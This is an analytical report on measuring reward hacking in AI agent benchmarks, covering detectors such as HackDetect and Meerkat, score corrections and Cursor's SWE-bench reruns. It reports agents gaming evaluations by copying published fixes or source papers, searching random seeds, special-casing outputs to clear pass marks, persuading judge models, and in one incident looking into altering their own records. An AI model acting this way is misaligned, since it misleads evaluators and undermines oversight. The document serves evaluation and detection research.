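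For each candidate, the judge looks for evidence of every link in the Expose, Exploit, Mislead chain. The score isn't misleading if the agent reads a hidden file but its submission doesn't depend on it, if it copies hidden answers but gets no credit for them, or if it ignores the shortcut. In AutoLab, a set of research and engineering tasks, the container for one database task held the expected results, but the agent never opened them and wrote a real program.

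The judge has to cite the exact records behind each verdict, and a program rejects any citation to a file or line that doesn't exist. This makes verdicts easy for others to check. But the judge never reviews an exploit that the filter misses. Luo and colleagues' judges avoid this problem by reading every pass, flagged or not.

Shao and colleagues applied HackDetect to 2,385 trajectories from 15 benchmarks. The share with a positive finding ranged from 0% to 67.0%, but the rates don't all measure the same thing. These are some of them:

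| Benchmark | Trajectories | Positive | How to read the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 67.0% | Passing runs by two models |
| AutoLab | 36 | 66.7% | Tasks with a shortcut, whether or not the agent used it |
| SWE-bench Verified | 106 | 21.7% | Preselected as suspicious |
| SWE-bench Pro | 130 | 10.8% | Preselected as suspicious |
| FrontierSWE | 42 | 9.5% | Small sample |
| Terminal-Bench | 52 | 7.7% | Preselected as suspicious |
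| DeepSWE | 111 | 4.5% | Not preselected |
| MLS-Bench Lite | 139 | 0% | Not preselected |

The preselected rows are poor estimates of how common exploits are on those benchmarks. If the 106 suspicious SWE-bench Verified runs had come from a set of 500 and the other 394 were clean, the overall rate would be 4.6% instead of 21.7%. SWE-bench Multilingual and WildClawBench, which the table leaves out, have the same problem.

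The Frontier Science rate is more informative. The benchmark's questions are based on published research, and an agent is supposed to work out the answer. In most of the positive runs, the agent instead found the source paper and copied from it. The rates were similar for GPT-5.5 (65.0%) and Kimi-k2.6 (69.7%), which suggests that the benchmark's design affects the rate more than either model's tendencies do.

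### Correcting a rate for the detector's mistakes

A detector misses some exploits and flags some honest work, so the share of runs it flags isn't the share with exploits. If someone has measured both kinds of error on hand-labelled runs, simple algebra can correct for them. Let *t* be the true share of exploited passes, *s* the share of exploits that the detector catches and *f* the share of clean runs that it wrongly flags. Then:

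observed rate = *s* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*)

Solving for *t* gives:

*t* = (observed rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Shao and colleagues hand-labelled 53 Frontier Science runs. HackDetect caught 29 of the 38 runs in which the agent had copied from the source, so *s* is 0.763. It wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 in which the agent had derived the answer, so *f* is 0.167. In the other three runs, the model had answered from memory without using any tools. HackDetect flagged none of them, and the calculation leaves them out. With an observed rate of 67%:

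*t* = (0.67 − 0.167) / (0.763 − 0.167) = 0.84

So about 84% of the passes may have come from copying, because HackDetect's misses outnumbered its false alarms. The estimate is loose because few runs were labelled. Based on the 38 copied runs, HackDetect could plausibly catch anywhere from 61% to 87% of copied runs, and based on the 12 clean runs, it could wrongly flag anywhere from 5% to 45% of clean ones. Allowing for both uncertainties, a standard approximation puts the true share of copied passes between about 63% and 100%. Labelling more runs would narrow this range, but running HackDetect on more unlabelled runs would hardly help.

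The correction also assumes that the hand-labelled runs are typical of the rest and that the human labels are right. It shouldn't be applied to other benchmarks. If HackDetect wrongly flagged 17% of clean runs everywhere, it should have flagged well over 100 of the 820 runs in the five sets where it flagged none. Its false-positive rate on those sets must be far lower, presumably because honest work there looks less like copying.

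When exploits are rare, false alarms matter more than misses. METR (2025) tested monitors on 10,919 agent transcripts and found that the best caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. If such a monitor catches 85% and checks 1,000 passes, of which 20 are exploited, it will catch 17 of those and wrongly flag 49 honest ones. Only about a quarter of its flags will be correct. The formula still recovers the true rate of 2%, but someone has to read the 66 flagged passes to decide which to remove from a score.

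### Exploits that look like ordinary work

Some exploits are hard to see in the submitted code but clear from the trajectory. One Terminal-Bench task involves Core War, a game in which small programs try to disable each other inside a simulated computer. Luo and colleagues describe how GPT-5.6 Sol read the simulator's code and found that its random seed depended on the numbers in the competing programs. The model added a number that had no effect on how its program played, tried 32 values and kept the one whose seed gave the most favorable games. The submission contained only the final value, while the trajectory included the search for it.

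Other exploits look normal even in the trajectory. An auditor could recognise the causal-discovery shortcut, for example, only by knowing how the task generator ordered the variables. Auditors therefore need to know how the benchmark works as well as what the agent did.

Shao and colleagues rank this kind of exploit among the hardest to detect and copying public answers as the easiest. In the audits with complete records, they found that copied public answers accounted for 303 of 352 misleading passes, and they concluded that the most common exploits are the easiest to find. They may be right, but an audit that missed most of the hard-to-detect exploits would produce the same pattern.

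Sometimes the full record doesn't settle whether a pass was exploited. In another Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.5 wrote a program to reproduce a picture and compared its output with the target. It then added a special case for part of one row of pixels, which raised the similarity from 0.988 to 0.994, above the pass mark of 0.99. Luo and colleagues' judges called the pass unearned but didn't find enough evidence of a violation.

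### Weak and easily persuaded judges

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested how well language models spot exploits. Its dataset, TRACE, has 517 coding trajectories, of which 249 contain no exploits. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the trajectories, with instructions to make the exploits subtle, and three software engineers checked them.

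GPT-5.2, the best detector, had an F1 score of 45% when it read one trajectory at a time. F1 combines the share of exploits a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct. The score is averaged over exploited and clean runs and isn't the percentage of exploits GPT-5.2 caught. A detector that flagged nothing would score about 33%, and one that flagged runs by coin toss would score about 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged a clean run but missed most of the exploits.

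METR's monitors did much better, but the two results are hard to compare. METR used a different measure, and its transcripts came from agents attempting its own tasks, some of them prompted to misbehave. TRACE's exploits are meant to be difficult, and the detectors date from January 2026, so newer ones may be better. An evaluator who relies on a detector should test it on hand-labelled runs from the benchmark being evaluated.

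When detectors had to name the type of exploit, they did well on changes to tests but badly on leaked information and misused tools. Leaks were the main problem in both large audits of real benchmarks. Simple rules can flag many leaks, for example by looking for commands that display a later commit, so there is good reason to combine rules with a judge.

Detectors also tended to excuse an exploit if the user in the transcript had accepted the work or the agent had been open about its poor quality. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) reports a similar weakness, that a model judge often accepts an agent's sophisticated justification for an exploit. Having the judge assess the commands and files before it reads the agent's explanation may help. This shouldn't reduce accuracy much, since METR found that access to the model's reasoning made little difference to detecting reward hacking.

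### Patterns across many runs

GPT-5.2's score on TRACE rose from 45% to 63% when it could compare trajectories in groups. Comparison helps because a strange step is easier to notice beside ordinary ones. The detectors identified exploits better when most trajectories in the group contained none. An evaluator could give the judge several attempts at the same task, including some by models that had no access to the suspected shortcut.

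*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown et al., 2026) extends this to whole collections of runs. Its tool, Meerkat, groups similar trajectories and gives the groups to an auditing agent, along with a plain-language description of what to look for. The agent decides which groups to examine, compares runs and reports any set of runs that together show a violation.

Stein and colleagues applied Meerkat to 364 trajectories from the submission that then led the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, with a reported pass rate of 81.8%. The scaffold had given the agent files of notes, which clearly contained the exact answer for two tasks. One note recorded that an earlier run had failed because it gave the wrong answer, and included the expected one. They replaced the result of every run that mentioned the notes with the result from the next-best submission that used the same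 model. The pass rate fell to 71.7%, which would have put the submission in 14th place. This adjustment may be too harsh, because they found clear answers in the notes for only two tasks, and the agent might have passed some of the others without help.

Meerkat found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%), about four times as many as earlier audits had found. Much of the increase could come from a more thorough search, since looking up a published solution is usually visible in a single trajectory. On ImpossibleBench, Meerkat did only slightly better than judges that read one run at a time, which already did well. The strongest evidence that some violations can't be seen in a single run comes from a different problem, in which an attacker splits a harmful request across many innocent-looking conversations. For benchmark audits, it makes sense to judge each pass separately first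 and then search the whole collection for repeated files, constants or phrases.

All these methods assume the trajectory is accurate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents in the July 2026 OpenAI incident that METR examined also looked into altering their own records. The harness should therefore store the trajectory where the agent can't reach it, and an auditor should compare it with a separate record, such as the network log.

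## Correcting a score for exploited passes

An audit can identify which passes an agent earned through exploits, but not what the agent would have scored without them. To publish a score, an evaluator can count those passes as successes, count them as failures, exclude them, or rerun the tasks after fixing the exploits.

### Four treatments of the same run

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once each. It passes 40 honestly, passes 30 through exploits and fails 30. It could have solved 15 of the 30 exploited tasks without an exploit, so its honest score would be 55%, but the evaluator doesn't know this.

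| Treatment of exploited passes | Score | Question it answers | Likely error as a measure of the intended skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 70% | How often does the agent get credit in this environment? | Too high |
| Count as failures | 40% | How often does it pass without an exploit when exploits are available? | Too low |
| Drop | 57% (40 of 70) | How often does it pass in the attempts that remain? | Too high if it mostly exploits tasks it can't solve |
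| Rerun with shortcuts closed | About 55% | How often does it pass without the known shortcuts? | Too high if other shortcuts remain, too low if the closure also removes honest help |

Counting exploited passes as failures makes sense if the score is meant to reward following the rules, but it understates skill whenever an agent exploits a task it could have solved honestly. The corrected score also depends on the accuracy of the audit, since every false alarm lowers it and every missed exploit raises it.

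Dropping the exploited passes assumes that the agent would have solved those tasks at the same rate as the rest. In the example, the agent solved 57% of the other tasks and would have solved 50% of the exploited ones, so the error is small. It would be much larger if the agent had used exploits only when it was stuck.

A rerun comes closest to measuring what the evaluator wants to know, and it doesn't require anyone to decide which passes were exploited. But it needs a second set of runs, and the two scores will differ somewhat by chance.

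### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on this choice. METR reports the result as a 50% time horizon, the task length at which it expects an agent to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent can work by itself.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For other tasks, it relies on estimates. The agent then attempts each task six times, human reviewers check any runs flagged for possible exploits, and METR fits a curve to the results. The formula for time horizons that METR (2026) gives corresponds to this curve:

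chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to complete a task, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the value of *t* at which the chance of success is one half. β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR also reported what happened under two other treatments:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
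|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest estimate would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR said it did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

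The estimate of over 270 hours is an extrapolation because, if almost every attempt counts as a success, the curve falls to 50% only at task lengths far beyond those METR used. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks, and that applies to the 71-hour estimate as well.

Dropping the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. If an agent passes 90% of one-hour tasks, its time horizon is 9 hours when the curve's β is 1 and 81 hours when β is 0.5. Results on one-hour tasks can't distinguish the two cases, but results on nine-hour tasks can, because the agent would pass 50% of them in the first case and 75% in the second. An evaluator who drops the attempts at nine-hour tasks loses that evidence.

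METR had few long tasks to begin with. After it enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January 2026, the set had only 31 tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. METR calculates a confidence interval by repeatedly sampling at random from its groups of tasks, the tasks within them and the attempts, and refitting the curve each time. With so few long tasks left, some samples probably contain almost no failures on long tasks, which would explain an upper limit of 11,400 hours, or more than five working years.

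The estimates also depend on the shape of the curve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that METR's curve fits some task lengths better than others. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. With fewer long tasks, an estimate relies more on the curve's assumed shape.

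METR did not report a rerun with the shortcuts closed. A rerun would have kept the long tasks in the data, but METR would first have had to repair each task the model had exploited. METR has since added tasks that take people far longer, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Losing a few long tasks should therefore matter less.

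### When the treatment matters less

The same choice mattered much less when METR tested an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November 2025. A monitoring model flagged 27 of 385 runs, and reviewers confirmed 14 of those as reward hacks. Counting the 14 as failures reduced the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. Reclassifying fewer than 4% of the runs cut the estimate by more than a quarter, so a low exploit rate can still require a large correction.

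METR also reviewed many failed runs by an earlier version of the model and found seven tasks that were faulty or unclear. Excluding them raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this procedure highly biased because it had examined only failures. An audit that examines only passes has the opposite bias, since it can lower a score but never raise it. An evaluator who wants an accurate score should look for unfair failures as well as exploited passes.

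The best way to treat exploited passes also depends on what the score is for. A safety team that wants to show a model is below some dangerous level of capability can count them as successes, because this normally overstates what the model can do. METR did this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and also excluded the seven faulty tasks. The result was 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval of 2 to 17.4 hours, which METR still considered far from concerning.

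The same approach did not work for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the high estimate was over 270 hours. METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. Exploits in those other benchmarks would mostly have made the model look stronger, so they don't undermine this conclusion much. But OpenAI developed the model, supplied the scores, and had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

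For a buyer, the cautious estimate is the score with exploits counted as failures, and a rerun is better if one is available.

### Cursor's rerun of SWE-bench Pro

Cursor ran both an audit and a rerun, so the treatments can be compared on the same benchmark. Jain reports that Claude Opus 4.8 Max originally scored 87.1% on SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks. The auditing agent, which did not know which attempts had passed, found that in 63% of the passes the model had retrieved the fix instead of deriving it. Cursor then reran the benchmark with the project history removed and almost all network access blocked, and the score fell to 73.0%.

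These percentages correspond to about 637 passes in the original run, of which about 401 retrieved the fix and 236 did not. The strict rerun had about 534 passes. The treatments give very different scores:

| Treatment | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count retrieved passes as successes | 637 of 731 | 87.1% |
| Count retrieved passes as failures | 236 of 731 | 32% |
| Drop retrieved passes | 236 of 330 | 72% |
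| Drop every attempt that retrieved the fix | 236 of 249 | 95% |
| Strict rerun | 534 of 731 | 73.0% |

Opus solved nearly three-quarters of the tasks in the rerun, where it had no access to the published fixes. That was 14 percentage points below its original score. The audit attributed 55 points of the original score to retrieved fixes, but subtracting all 55 would leave only about a third of the tasks and understate how many Opus could solve without them.

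Opus could have earned an estimated three-quarters of its retrieved passes without looking up the fix. This assumes that all 236 of its other passes survived the rerun and that no earlier failure became a pass. In that case, 534 − 236 = 298 of the strict passes came from the 401 tasks that Opus had previously passed after retrieving the fix.

Dropping only the passes that retrieved the fix gives a score of 72%, while dropping every attempt that retrieved it gives 95%, so "we excluded the exploited runs" doesn't fully describe the method. The scores differ because some attempts retrieved the fix and still failed, and the first method keeps those failures in the total. The auditor found retrieval in about 66% of all attempts, or roughly 482, if its two main categories (fixes from the web and fixes from the history) don't overlap. About 81 of those attempts failed.

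The 95% is higher than the original score, even though the correction was meant to remove inflation. Opus probably searched less often on tasks it found easy, so the remaining 249 attempts were not a fair sample. The 72% is close to the strict score only because Opus happened to solve the retrieved tasks at about the same rate as the others. An evaluator could not have known this without a rerun.

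### What the estimate assumes

The three-quarters figure would be different if some results changed between runs by chance. If 24 of the 236 other passes failed in the rerun, then 322 of the 401 retrieved passes were recoverable, or 80%. If all 236 passed again but 15 of the original failures became passes, the figure is 283 of 401, or 71%. The overall drop of 14 points is too large to be due to chance, because even if the two runs were independent, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores would be less than three points.

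The estimate also depends on the auditor, and Jain doesn't give its error rate. The auditor may have mistaken some independent repairs for copies, since two correct fixes for a small bug can look alike. If only 55% of the passes were really retrieved, counting them as failures would give a score of 39% instead of 32%. The 14-point drop wouldn't change, because the rerun doesn't use the auditor's verdicts.

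The strict environment may also have removed legitimate help, such as documentation or the project's earlier history. If some of the 103 passes that disappeared depended on that help, the drop overstates how much the copied fixes inflated the score.

SWE-bench Pro's overly strict tests could have a similar effect. An agent that copies the human fix matches any details that the tests require but the instructions omit, while an agent that writes its own correct repair may miss them and fail. Closing the shortcuts can therefore expose unfair tests that copying had hidden, and the strict score may understate the agent's skill.

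Other errors make the strict score too high. Opus may have memorised some of the fixes in training or found shortcuts that Cursor hadn't closed. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that shortcuts remained in SWE-bench Pro V2, a later, repaired version of the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was told to attack 100 tasks, once with only the information an agent normally has and once with the tests visible, and the audit found working exploits for 23 of them. One task called for a general program for rewriting queries, and the exploit was a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Because the model was trying to cheat, this isn't a rate for ordinary agents, but an evaluator should still audit the strict rerun.

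The 14 points also apply only to Cursor's setup, since its prompts affected how often models looked for the fix. Ideally, the two runs would differ only in whether the shortcuts are available.

Cursor also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells a competing model, Composer 2.5, and has its own private benchmark, CursorBench. But the results were unfavorable to Composer, whose score fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the study's largest drop on SWE-bench Pro. Jain writes that the original score "mixed coding ability with access to known fixes". The findings do support Cursor's case for private benchmarks, so an independent replication would be useful. A separate study by Dan and colleagues gives the findings some support, because another model's passes fell by a similar amount when they blocked GitHub.

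### The Mislead gap

Shao and colleagues define a general measure of inflation, which they call the Mislead gap:

*G* = score with the shortcut − score on the same task without it

For Opus in Cursor's study, subtracting the comparison score from the original score gives *G* = 0.871 − 0.730 = 0.141. The comparison score can come from a rerun after a repair, a test that removes only the shortcut, or honest attempts at the same tasks. HackDetect's judging model never estimates the comparison score. When no comparison is defensible, Shao and colleagues report that the original score is misleading but don't say by how much.

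They found usable comparisons for five cases:

| Case | Type of shortcut | Mislead gap |
|---|---|---|
| Empty book summary in WildClawBench | The scoring accepted an invalid submission | 1.00 |
| One EdgeBench task | A loophole in the scoring | 0.859 |
| Another EdgeBench task | Feedback revealed the hidden targets | 0.835 |
| Causal discovery | The order of the variables revealed the answer | 0.621 |
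| Frontier Science | The agent found the source paper | 0.447 |

In all five cases, the shortcut produced a large part of the score. But the table includes only cases with a known shortcut and a comparison score, so the five gaps are weak evidence of the average inflation on any benchmark. Shao and colleagues do not claim to show that average, and they constructed the causal-discovery case themselves.

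The comparisons also measure different things. The empty summary's corrected score is zero because there was nothing to assess, so the gap of 1.00 is the size of the scoring error and doesn't show that the model couldn't summarise a chapter. The causal-discovery comparison is closer to a strict rerun because it is between scores with and without the clue.

The Frontier Science gap is harder to interpret. Attempts that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, and the rest averaged 0.403. The comparison covers the same tasks, but the agents determined which attempts used the paper. An attempt that failed to find the paper may have been worse in other ways, in which case the gap would overstate the effect of using the paper. Rerunning every task with access to the papers blocked would be a better test.

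A large gap in a few cases can have little effect on a benchmark's overall score. If 5% of tasks have a gap of 0.8 and the rest have none, the score is inflated by only four percentage points. Cursor found a shortcut that was very common but often unnecessary. If the retrieved fixes explain the whole drop, they added about 103 passes, an average gap of 0.26 over the 401 passes that used one. An evaluator needs to know both how many passes used a shortcut and how much it helped.

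### How school testing checks for inflated scores

Education researchers faced a similar problem when American states began to judge schools by their test scores. Scores rose, but researchers could not easily tell whether pupils had learned more or schools had become better at preparing them for that test. To check, they compared the gains with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test given to a sample of pupils. Schools have little reason to prepare for NAEP because it has no direct consequences for them.

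The best-known example of test-score inflation is the "Texas miracle" of the 1990s. According to Daniel Koretz, a researcher who studies such inflation, minority students in Texas made large gains on the state's high-stakes test but much smaller gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (Education Week, 2008). *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* later found considerable inflation, which it defines as gains on a high-stakes test that outpace those on a low-stakes one, in several states with quite different testing systems.

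The strict rerun checks an agent's benchmark score much as NAEP checks a state test score, under conditions where the suspected cause of inflation is absent. It is in some ways a more direct check, because it uses the same tasks and scoring as the original run. A state test and NAEP have different questions, and *Nonparametric Comparisons of High-Stakes and Low-Stakes Trends* (Thiessen, Magda and Ho, 2008) points out that comparisons between them can change with the choice of pass mark or score scale. An agent can also start again with no memory of its first attempt, whereas a pupil who retakes a test may remember the questions.

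A second test can reveal inflation that nobody has explained yet, whereas a strict rerun removes only the shortcuts the evaluator knows about. The rerun also leaves the model's training unchanged, so a memorised answer raises both the original score and the rerun score. An evaluator needs new tasks to detect training contamination, which is the closer parallel to test preparation in schools.

However, the cause of a gap between two tests is often unclear. In *Relationship Between Test Security Policies and Test Score Manipulations*, Thiessen (2008) found that state test scores rose significantly more than NAEP scores between 2003 and 2007. He then rated every state's rules against cheating by school staff, such as giving hints or changing answers. States with better rules did not have significantly smaller gaps. Cheating may have caused little of the gap, or the written rules may have had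 little effect in schools.

Others doubt that high stakes cause inflation at all. *Source of Lake Wobegon* argues that the evidence is thin and relies partly on a study of one unnamed school district with unnamed tests. Agent evaluators can get more direct evidence, because a trajectory can show an agent copying the answer. They may also find it easier to get permission. Koretz said that state officials had often turned him and other researchers away when they asked to check whether gains were real. By contrast, anyone can rerun a public benchmark on a publicly available model.

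IES, the research arm of the US Department of Education, describes a project to develop "self-monitoring assessments", which are school tests with extra questions that reveal score inflation. Schools can't prepare for these questions by learning the test's usual patterns, so a school whose pupils do much better on the ordinary questions than on the extra ones probably has inflated scores.

An agent benchmark could do the same by mixing newly written tasks with tasks from public projects and reporting the two pass rates separately. If an agent passed 85% of the public tasks and 65% of the new ones, the 20-point difference would include the effects of copied answers, memorised answers and any difference in difficulty. The builder would therefore first need to check that the two sets are equally hard, perhaps by timing human programmers.

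## Comparing models that exploit at different rates

A buyer choosing between models needs every score on the leaderboard corrected for exploits. Some models gain far more than others from the same exploits, so uncorrected scores can rank a weaker model above a stronger one and can make progress between versions look faster than it is.

### How closing the shortcuts changed a ranking

Cursor also compared standard and strict scores on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of similar tasks in several programming languages. Jain gives both scores for 18 model settings, five of which appear here. The word in brackets shows how much effort the model could spend on a task.

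| Model setting | Standard score | Rank of 18 | Strict score | Rank of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 1 | 82.03% | 1 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 3 | 80.47% | 3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 9 | 71.60% | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 10 | 75.20% | 11 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 15 | 76.06% | 8 |

Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points in the standard setup but trailed it by 4.5 in the strict one, where Cursor blocked the shortcuts. Composer's score fell by 7.5 points between the two setups, while Opus 4.6's fell by only 0.3. A company choosing a model to fix bugs in its own private code would probably have picked the weaker one if it relied on the standard scores.

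Jain gives no margins of error, and a lead of 2.8 points could easily be noise. The swing of 7.3 points between the setups is harder to attribute to chance, especially since the same thing happened on SWE-bench Pro, where Composer lost 20.7 points and Opus 4.6 lost less than one.

The shortcuts also exaggerated progress. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, both at maximum effort, the standard score rose by 14.8 points and the strict score by 6.0, so about 60% of the apparent improvement came from access to the history and the web. From Opus 4.7 to 4.8, the standard score rose by 6.4 points and the strict score by 1.6.

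The same model can gain different amounts from exploits at different effort settings. Without the exploits, GPT-5.5 lost 1.1 points at medium effort, 2.6 at high and 3.4 at the highest setting. Opus 4.8 lost 9.1 points at maximum effort and between 3.8 and 5.2 at its three lowest settings. A model that works longer on a problem has more time both to solve it and to find an existing answer.

### When better models also exploit more

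Composer was easy to catch because its rank changed. Inflation is harder to notice when the most skilled models are also the best at exploiting, because the ranking then stays correct. In this invented example, each model solves some tasks honestly and exploits a share of the rest:

| Model | Intended skill | Share of remaining tasks it exploits | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0% | 40 |
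| B | 50 | 20% | 60 |
| C | 60 | 50% | 80 |

The order is right, but each ten-point improvement looks like twenty, so anyone who extrapolates the trend will be badly wrong.

In Cursor's results, settings with higher strict scores tended to lose more points. The correlation across the 18 settings is 0.42, or 0.67 without Composer. Several settings use the same model, so these figures are only a rough guide.

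School testing has a close parallel. Test designers check each question's "discrimination", meaning how well it separates people with high overall ability from those with low ability, and they usually treat the most discriminating questions as the best. Masters (1988), in *Item discrimination*, warned that very high discrimination can be a sign of a fault. A question may also unintentionally measure a second trait. If that trait tends to be stronger in people with more of the intended one, they get an extra advantage on the question, and it separates them from the others more sharply than it should.

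His examples of such traits include test-wiseness (skill at taking tests) and opportunity to learn. Suppose a mathematics test has one question on a topic that only the top class has studied. Strong pupils do well on it partly because they are strong and partly because they have studied the topic. The question looks excellent in the statistics, but it partly measures which class a pupil was in.

A leaked fix can likewise make a coding task separate models more sharply. Say a weak model passes an ordinary task 40% of the time and a strong one 60%. On a task where only the strong model finds the published fix, the rates might be 40% and 90%. A builder who keeps the tasks that best separate models will keep the leaky ones. Masters adds that weighting questions by how well they separate test-takers can make the problem worse, and a combined index that gives such tasks extra weight would have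 the same effect.

The 18 scores on the standard version of SWE-bench Multilingual cover a range of 15.9 points, against 10.4 on the strict version, and much of the extra spread came from leaks. Builders normally want a benchmark that spreads models out, so the standard version looks like the better test. It would make sense to search for leaks first in the tasks that separate models most.

### Why agreement between benchmarks is weak evidence

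Several benchmarks may rank the models in much the same order, but a shared shortcut can produce that agreement by itself.

Suppose two benchmarks measure completely unrelated skills, but a model that searches the web gains the same number of points on both. If skill and searching are also unrelated, and each skill varies equally across models, then:

correlation between the benchmarks = variance from searching / (variance from skill + variance from searching)

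If models' tendency to search for fixes adds as much variance to each benchmark's scores as skill does, two benchmarks that test unrelated skills will still correlate at 0.5. Real coding benchmarks test overlapping skills, so their correlation will be higher, but the correlation alone can't show how much of it comes from searching. SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual both take bugs from public projects, and Cursor found agents exploiting both. The correlation between their standard scores therefore partly reflects which models look up fixes.

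Some models' scores can be inflated even when a benchmark's scores correlate highly with those from a cleaner test. The standard and strict scores in Jain's table correlate at 0.88, yet Composer falls from ninth place to last under strict scoring.

One kind of evidence test designers look for is convergent evidence, which is agreement between different methods of measuring the same skill. For bug repair, a benchmark builder could compare models' scores on a public benchmark with their scores on tasks from private code, or with engineers' ratings of their repairs in daily work. These other measures have their own faults, but they are unlikely to favour the same models for the same wrong reason.

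Hong (2026) used a method of this kind in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Six models attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of employees, including the two models at the top of its index of benchmark results. A fix on GitHub couldn't have distorted the results of this check. But the check doesn't show that exploits had inflated the benchmark results, because an employee's job takes more than the skills the benchmarks cover.

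Discriminant evidence shows that a score does not correlate with something it should be independent of. A benchmark builder could test models on two different skills, such as bug repair and data analysis, each with and without web access. The two bug-repair scores should correlate more strongly than the bug-repair and data-analysis scores obtained with web access. If the two scores with web access correlate most strongly, they probably measure how well models search.

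Masters's point implies a limit to this test. If skilled models are better at exploiting, even a coding score that isn't inflated by exploits will correlate with a measure of exploitation. A correlation can be a reason for suspicion, but closing the shortcut and rerunning the tasks is a much better way to determine whether exploits inflated the scores.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* argues that rankings by average score don't carry over to new settings, and proposes ranking each configuration by how well its place in one setting predicts its place in another. It acknowledges that the existing evidence is too thin to confirm its argument. A ranking that carries over would be more useful to buyers, but it would be no improvement if it carried over only to other exploitable benchmarks.

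### Violation rates on SWE-bench Pro

Luo and colleagues compared models by how often their passes involved a violation, meaning an exploit with evidence of intent. These are their results for SWE-bench Pro:

| Model | Attempts per task | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 3 | 49 | 12 | 24% | 15–38% |
| Fable 5 | 1 | 49 | 36 | 73% | 60–84% |
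| Fable 5.1 | 1 | 36 | 4 | 11% | 4–25% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 1 | 104 | 2 | 2% | 1–7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 104 | 71 | 68% | 59–76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 96 | 0 | 0% | 0–4% |

The exploit rate rose steeply and then fell sharply. The intervals are too far apart for chance to explain either change, but the runs differed in several other ways.

Luo and colleagues compared each company's models on tasks that all of them had passed. This stops a model from looking worse just because it passed more of the tasks that are easy to exploit. Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 had 49 passed tasks in common. Fable 5.1 passed only 36 of the 49, so the researchers calculated its exploit rate from those 36.

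The change matters because Fable 5 had passed 12 of the 13 tasks that dropped out with a violation. If a newer model stops copying the fix for a task and then fails it, the task drops out of the calculation instead of counting as an honest attempt. On the remaining 36 tasks, Fable 5's violation rate was 67%. A builder could avoid this problem by dividing by all the tasks attempted. On the full set of 70, Fable 5 had violations on 56% and Fable 5.1 on 6%.

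The number of attempts also differed. Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task, and a task counted as a violation if any passing attempt contained one. That tends to raise its violation rate, so the true increase from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 may be larger than the table shows.

The more serious difference is in the agents' access to the web and to the projects' histories. The researchers used existing runs and did not make this access the same for every model. The two companies' models also had different scaffolds and sets of tasks, so the table can't show whether Fable 5 exploits more than GPT-5.6 Sol.

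Violations also account for only part of the inflation. GPT-5.1 Codex had almost none, but another 28% of its passes were unearned, without enough evidence of intent to count as violations. If both kinds are counted, the share of unearned passes among OpenAI's models rose from 30% to 70%, then fell to 4%. That rise is smaller than the table suggests, but the fall is nearly as large as the one in the table.

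Fable 5.1 scores lower than Fable 5 on the ordinary count, but higher if violations count as failures. Fable 5 passed 52 of the 70 tasks (74%) and Fable 5.1 passed 36 (51%). Counting violations as failures reduces these totals to 13 (19%) for Fable 5 and 32 (46%) for Fable 5.1.

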